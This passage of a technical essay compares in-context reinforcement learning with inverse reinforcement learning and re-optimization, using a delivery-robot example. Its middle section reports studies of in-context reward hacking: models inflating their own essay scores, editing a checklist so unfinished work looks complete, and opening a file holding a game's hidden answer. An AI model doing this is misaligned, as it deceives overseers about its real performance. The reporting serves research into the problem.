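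The rewards shift the model's output in the intended direction, but a failed program with a low score is still more than three times as likely to reappear as a program that was never in the context. Moving the best program to the end of the context had a much larger effect than its score did. A robot controlled by such a model might therefore be more likely to try the bridge again when its context includes a record of its failures.

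The two sets of results may differ because they came from different models. Song and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 and kept as many earlier attempts as would fit, while Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-range models and showed them at most ten earlier attempts. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models or networks trained specifically for ICRL. Networks trained for ICRL can follow rewards, as algorithm distillation did when the rewarding arms of a bandit were reversed. Better scores over repeated attempts are not enough to show that a general-purpose model is optimizing the reward it receives.

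### When the reward is wrong

An agent that follows its rewards will also follow faulty ones. Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor that gives it 20 when the parcel leaves its tray. The designers assumed this would happen only at the customer's door. After a failed crossing, the robot tries putting the parcel down on the spot. The sensor gives it the 20, and from then on the robot unloads every parcel as soon as it sets off. The return recorded in its context is 19 per parcel, but the true return is −1.

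An agent can use feedback in its context to raise its score without doing what people wanted, even though its weights never change. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, one of two studies that provided early evidence of it in 2024, Pan, He and colleagues had one model both edit and judge college application essays over five rounds. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. The gap was clear when the editor and the judge were given the same history, but was not statistically significant when they were given different amounts of it. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

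In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues showed models their reward and asked them to reflect before trying again. In one task, a model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but did it in 2% of runs with reflection, and the most susceptible model did it in 97%. These rates come from tasks in which honest work could not earn a high reward, so they don't indicate how often models cheat in ordinary use. But they show that testing a model on single attempts can miss behaviour that emerges once it learns from its rewards.

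More recent evidence involves mistaken feedback. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models programming problems with four visible tests and swapped the expected answers of two of them. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. A correct program fails only the two altered tests, so all the feedback it receives is false. The researchers measured real performance with separate hidden tests that were all correct.

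| Model | Correct at first | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.7% |

Of two models from 2025, GPT-5 often broke its program in response to a wrong test and repaired it in the next round, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often accumulated errors, although it improved with each revision on the original tests. For most models, the most common fault was that the program drifted into solving a different problem, as if to correct a misreading of the instructions. Obvious tricks such as hard-coding the expected answer were less common.

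That inference is not unreasonable when a test contradicts the instructions, and half of the visible tests were wrong. The model has to decide whether to trust the instructions or the tests, and training can influence that decision. After ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the number of times Qwen3 8B changed its program to satisfy a wrong test rose from 229 to 855. When Chen and colleagues included wrong tests in the training, that number fell to 85, and the model's performance rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions despite the false feedback. However, the model did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, perhaps because it had become more reluctant to accept valid criticism.

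Memory can also preserve a shortcut once the agent finds one. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the answer hidden in a file they could open. Two of the five models never opened it. The other three often played several games before opening it, then almost always did so again in later games. In separate tests on single games, explicitly forbidding such tricks made them less common but did not stop them.

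### Compared with a wrongly inferred reward

An inferred reward would probably have avoided the tray sensor's mistake. If the demonstrator had only wanted an empty tray, she would have put the parcel down at once, but she carried it all the way to the customer, so IRL can rule out that explanation. An inferred reward can still contain mistakes that do harm only after the dynamics change, such as the bonus for crossing. A sensor can be wrong from the start, in any way its designer failed to consider.

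An inferred reward also exists before the robot acts, so engineers can test it in a simulator with a failing bridge and see which route it scores highest. They can't test a human rater's future scores this way, but the rater can respond to events that nobody foresaw. If she finds her parcel in the street, she can give a low score, while a fixed reward function would keep repeating its error.

That responsiveness also gives the agent a way to influence its reward. It can sway a judge with a well-written but worse essay, or edit a checklist. The robot can't influence a function computed from reliable observations in this way, but it can still look for states that the function overrates.

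The amount of damage also depends on how thoroughly the agent optimizes. A robot re-optimized with the false bonus crosses the failing bridge from the first delivery. An in-context learner must discover an error in the reward before exploiting it, and some language models respond so weakly to rewards that they may never exploit it. The same weakness would make them slow to respond when someone corrects the reward.

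## How large a change can in-context adaptation absorb?

An agent with the right goal can still fail if its training didn't prepare it for the change it meets. Suppose the delivery robot trained only on sound bridges and bridges that work one time in ten. It learned to use a bridge until the first failure and then take the detour for good, because in training a single failure proved that the bridge was the bad kind. The table shows its return per delivery on four bridges after it has switched to the detour.

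| New bridge | Adaptive robot, after its first failure | Clone that always crosses | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works one time in ten, as in training | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Works one time in fifty | 10 | −33 | 10 |
| Works half the time | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Drawbridge that blocks three attempts, then opens | 10 | 13 | 13 |

The bridge that works one time in fifty is outside the training range, but this does no harm because the detour is still the right response. The bridge that works half the time lies between the two training values, but the robot loses 5 on every delivery there. The drawbridge is a new kind of change because it fails in a pattern instead of with a fixed probability, and the clone does better there than the robot that adapts. How well the robot adapts depends on whether training covered the right response, which distance from the training range only roughly predicts.

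More evidence may not help an agent adapt to dynamics that were absent from its training. An ideal learner gives those dynamics no weight and converges on whichever familiar ones fit best. A neural network only approximates such a learner and may do better by interpolating, but this isn't guaranteed.

Ajay, Gupta and colleagues warned in 2022 that learned adaptive policies often work only on the exact mix of tasks they trained on. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift Via Performing Lifelong In-Context Learning* (Xu, Li and Ren, 2024) presents a transformer designed to withstand changes in that mix. Broader training has since extended the range of changes these agents can handle. LocoFormer walked on stilts longer than any in its training. Vintix II matched its demonstrators on machine settings outside its training range, but it mostly failed at new manipulation tasks.

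Identifying the new dynamics is also not enough if the policy hasn't learned how to respond to them. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (Mráz and Biedenkapp, 2026) tested policies on physical parameters inside, below and above the training range. The policies had no memory, but some received the true parameter as an input, which amounts to perfect system identification. On a walking robot with an off-centre payload, the policy given the payload's position scored 31, averaged over all three regions, while the policy without it scored 92. The researchers suspect that the informed policy had overfitted to the three positions used in training. Moving the payload during training episodes raised the informed policy's score to 151. In a car-racing task, informed policies failed under both kinds of training.

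### When randomized dynamics leave little to infer

Inside the training range, a high score may not be evidence of adaptation. A policy without memory can also do well if the current state reveals the hidden dynamics, or if the dynamics hardly differ in the places the agent visits.

Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much is left to infer. Let θ stand for the hidden parameters, such as the strength of the wind, which stay fixed within an episode. Predictive headroom is the information that θ adds about the next state when the current state and action are already known:

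I(θ; s′ | s, a) = E[ D_KL( T_θ(· | s, a) ‖ T̄(· | s, a) ) ]

T_θ is the true transition function. T̄ is the best prediction without knowing θ. It averages the possible transition functions, weighting each by its probability given the state and action. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse T̄ predicts than T_θ, and E averages this over the situations in the collected data.

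For example, suppose half of all bridges always work and the rest work one time in ten. A robot making its first attempt should predict a 55% chance of success. Knowing the kind of bridge would improve its prediction by an average of 0.53 nats (natural units of information). This headroom is zero on the open road, where every step works the same way.

Smirnov and colleagues calculated the headroom in three simple environments, using 5,000 episodes of random actions in each. In the first, a hidden wind pushes an agent around a small walled grid. In the second, actions fail with a hidden probability of up to 90%. In the third, one of four hidden corners attracts a moving point. The table compares the headroom with two other measures of how much the dynamics differ, all in nats.

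| Environment | Difference across a fixed set of situations | Difference in the situations visited | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Failing actions | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attracting corner | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The winds differ greatly in their effects, but only 0.077 is left to infer. Part of the drop, from 0.871 to 0.620, comes from where the agent spends its time. When it is against a wall, for example, the wind can't push it any further. Most of the rest happens because the wind carries the agent to one side of the grid, so its position already indicates the wind's direction. Unequal episode lengths could also distort the wind figures, but the attracting corner shows a similar drop with equal-length episodes.

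When the researchers moved the agent to a random place every two steps, headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.723, although the winds were the same. With the attracting corner, moving the point every ten steps without changing its velocity raised headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143. Resetting the velocity as well raised it to 0.473, because the velocity had been providing evidence about the corner.

The failing actions resemble the failing bridge, but their headroom is low for a different reason. Four of the seven actions do nothing in an empty room, so nobody can tell whether they failed, and a single outcome of any of the other three is weak evidence of the probability of failure.

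An agent can therefore succeed under randomized dynamics without inferring anything from its context. For example, a walking robot's tilt and speed may reveal a heavy load without any memory of earlier steps. Low headroom also doesn't show that the hidden parameters are unimportant. A delivery robot that always takes the detour has no headroom because it never reaches the bridge, yet learning that the bridge is sound would be worth 6 per delivery. Headroom concerns next-state prediction under one policy, so researchers would have to recalculate it for each trained policy.

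A more direct test changes only the context. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) proposes giving an agent the same observation with two different histories. An agent that adapts in context should act differently in the two cases and earn more reward with the history that better describes the current environment. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they erased the robot hand's memory between flips of the cube.

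### When the world changes during deployment

Domain randomization usually changes the dynamics between episodes, and the agent often starts each one with an empty memory. On a real street, the bridge can fail on a Tuesday afternoon, when the robot's context is full of successful crossings. Run and Ding argue that this is a separate problem, because the agent must also decide which parts of its context still apply. They classify changes by three properties:

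| Property | Examples |
|---|---|
| What changes | Rewards, dynamics, observations, the effects of actions, instructions |
| How it unfolds | Abruptly, gradually, repeatedly, with the seasons |
| How the agent can tell | An announcement, immediate results, delayed results, unreliable signals |

An agent needs a different kind of memory for recurring changes in dynamics, such as a bridge that ices over every winter, than for abrupt, unannounced ones, such as a bridge that suddenly deteriorates.

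The value of an item in the context is defined as the expected return with that item minus the expected return without it. This value can change sign. The record of a failed crossing helps the robot while the bridge is failing, but once someone repairs the bridge, the same record reduces the robot's return by 6 per delivery. The robot cannot notice the repair because it no longer goes near the bridge.

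Occasionally retesting the bridge would solve this. If the attempt fails, the robot loses 3 on that delivery, but if the bridge is sound again, it gains 6 on that delivery and every later one. How often it should retest depends on how often bridges are repaired, which it can learn only if its training included repairs. A robot with a short memory would also retest, because it would forget the failure, but it would have to rediscover the ice every winter. Run and Ding therefore recommend testing agents both on changes that make old context useless and on changes that make it useful again.

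Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the ice-crossing game Frozen Lake and switched the map every 20 to 40 episodes. With fixed weights, the model then adapted to changing maps by favouring recent evidence, although it needed some forced random exploration at first. Its training had already exposed it to context that became outdated. Run and Ding regard the result as a proof of concept, since success on a small grid doesn't show whether larger agents can discard outdated instructions or memories.

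There is also a theoretical guarantee, for changing rewards. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, measure dynamic regret, the total reward lost compared with the best choice available at each moment. They prove that a transformer can learn to discard outdated information and restart its learning, which keeps its regret to the order of

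min{ √(JT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T }

plus terms for imperfect training. T is the number of decisions, J the number of periods between changes and Δ the total size of the changes. With 10,000 decisions and four stable periods, √(JT) is 200, or 0.02 per decision, ignoring constants. The transformer learns by imitating an algorithm that already handles change. The proof also allows the network's layers to grow wider as T increases, so it doesn't establish that a network of fixed size can keep adapting indefinitely.

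### Performance can decay when nothing changes

Even in a stable environment, adaptation may not last. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kwon, Moeini and colleagues trained agents to find a hidden goal among hidden hazards. The agents observe only their own position and movement, and learn where the goal and hazards are from the rewards and penalties in their context. Their weights stay fixed, and the context holds the latest 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes.

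Two simulated robots, Car and Point, then continued for 100 episodes on the same task. The table shows their return, with the penalty for touching hazards in brackets.

| Robot | Episode 20 | Episode 50 | Episode 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.911 (1.4) | 0.039 (0.2) | 0.045 (2.3) |
| Point | 0.642 (1.7) | Not stated | 0.339 (11.5) |

Car had almost stopped reaching its goal by episode 50, although its context was no longer than in training. This may be because the early exploration had dropped out of the context. Training also moved agents to a new task after a set number of episodes, so they may have had no practice at staying on one task for so long.

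A second experiment supports the idea that agents keep adapting for about as long as they were trained to. On a grid task, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues compared an agent trained with 300 steps of context to one trained with 1,500. Both could use 1,500 steps in the test. The 300-step agent was ahead after 10 episodes, with a return of 0.83 against 0.75, but by episode 50 it had fallen to 0.53 while the 1,500-step agent had reached 0.98. Similarly, AdA kept improving for longer when its training allowed more attempts.

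Adaptation does not inevitably decay as the context grows. *ReLIC* (Elawady et al., 2024) reports agents that adapt to unfamiliar houses using 64,000 steps of context. A designer could also clear the context at intervals, but the agent would then have to repeat its exploration.

### What learning by trial costs

On the failing bridge, the robot lost 3, once, by exploring. Mistakes on a real street can be much worse. Suppose again that one bridge in five is sound, so that using the bridge until it first fails earns about 10 more over ten deliveries than the detour, but that one failed crossing in twenty drops the robot into the river. The bridge fails in about 80% of cases, so the robot falls in about 4%. If a fall loses more than about 250, including all the deliveries the robot will never make, the detour is better.

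An agent could learn this caution by training with such falls. Without that training, it would try the bridge, and if it fell, it would have no later episode in which to use the lesson.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues limit such costs with a "shield". A separate network reads the context and predicts the future penalty of each action the policy is considering. The shield multiplies an action's chance of selection by

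exp( −max(0, predicted penalty − remaining budget) )

so actions that would probably exceed the budget become less likely. On the grid task, this cut the average penalty per episode from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the return from 0.62 to 0.90. But Car and Point at first incurred higher penalties with the shield than without it, because they had to touch some hazards to learn where they were. On a running robot whose movements the network predicted poorly, the shield cut penalties by 81% but also cut the return by 39%. The budget applies to the average over all episodes, so a costly first episode can be offset by careful later ones. This makes sense for scratches but not for a fall into the river.

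Planning from an inferred reward can let these mistakes happen in a model instead of in the real world. A robot re-optimized in a simulator can fall off the simulated bridge thousands of times without damage, then take the detour on its first real delivery. This works only if the simulator already represents the failing bridge. If the only way to estimate the chance of crossing safely is to try it, the planner takes the same risk as the in-context learner. The planner's advantage is that it can use other evidence, such as an engineer's inspection, even if no training environment contained one.

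The inferred reward may also leave out the danger, because a demonstrator who never fell into the river gave no evidence of how bad a fall would be. The planner may then accept the risk even with a perfect model of the bridge.

The two approaches can be combined. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) trains a transformer to infer the dynamics from its context and use them to plan. Run and Ding warn that such a planner can infer the wrong dynamics from old context and confidently act on them. However, its predictions make failures easier to diagnose. If it still predicts a successful crossing after several failures, it hasn't adapted to the new dynamics. If it predicts failure and heads for the bridge anyway, the fault is in its planning.

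### A fair comparison

Researchers have mostly tested in-context adaptation and re-optimization separately, and no one seems to have compared them directly on equal terms. Villin and colleagues came closest, but they did not include a policy with memory.

A fair experiment would give every method the same demonstrations, collected under several dynamics, and the same simulator for training. It would need at least these contenders:

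| Method | Uses an inferred reward | Optimizes again after the change | Uses its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy without memory | No | No | No |
| Cloned policy with memory | No | No | Yes |
| In-context agent trained on the inferred reward | In training | No | Yes |
| IRL with re-optimization | Yes | Yes | To estimate the dynamics |

Comparing the second and third rows would show how much the inferred reward contributes, and comparing the third and fourth would show how much re-optimization contributes. A policy optimized for the true reward and true dynamics would provide an upper limit.

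Each method would start in the old environment and build up a normal record of deliveries. The dynamics would then change without warning. Every method would have the same number of steps to respond, and all of those steps would count towards its return. Some changes should be inside the training range, some beyond it and some of a new kind. They should also alter the best behaviour enough that a robust policy can't succeed without adapting.

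Researchers could use the paired tests that Run and Ding describe to find out whether outdated records mislead the agents. These tests would run each agent from the same state with no history, with only current history, and with current history plus outdated records. The difference between the last two results is the harm done by the outdated records.

Computation is harder to equalize because the methods use it at different times. If preparation takes C units of computation and each change takes c, then n changes take C + nc. An in-context agent has a large C and a small c, while re-optimization usually has the reverse. If pretraining takes as much computation as 1,000 re-optimizations, it saves computation only after about 1,000 changes, though it may still be worthwhile for a robot that can't wait for a new policy. The experiment should therefore report both C and c, along with the delay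 before each method recovers.

All methods should be scored on the true reward, which none of them has access to. Irreversible failures should be counted separately, because the average over many deliveries can be good even when a few robots are lost.
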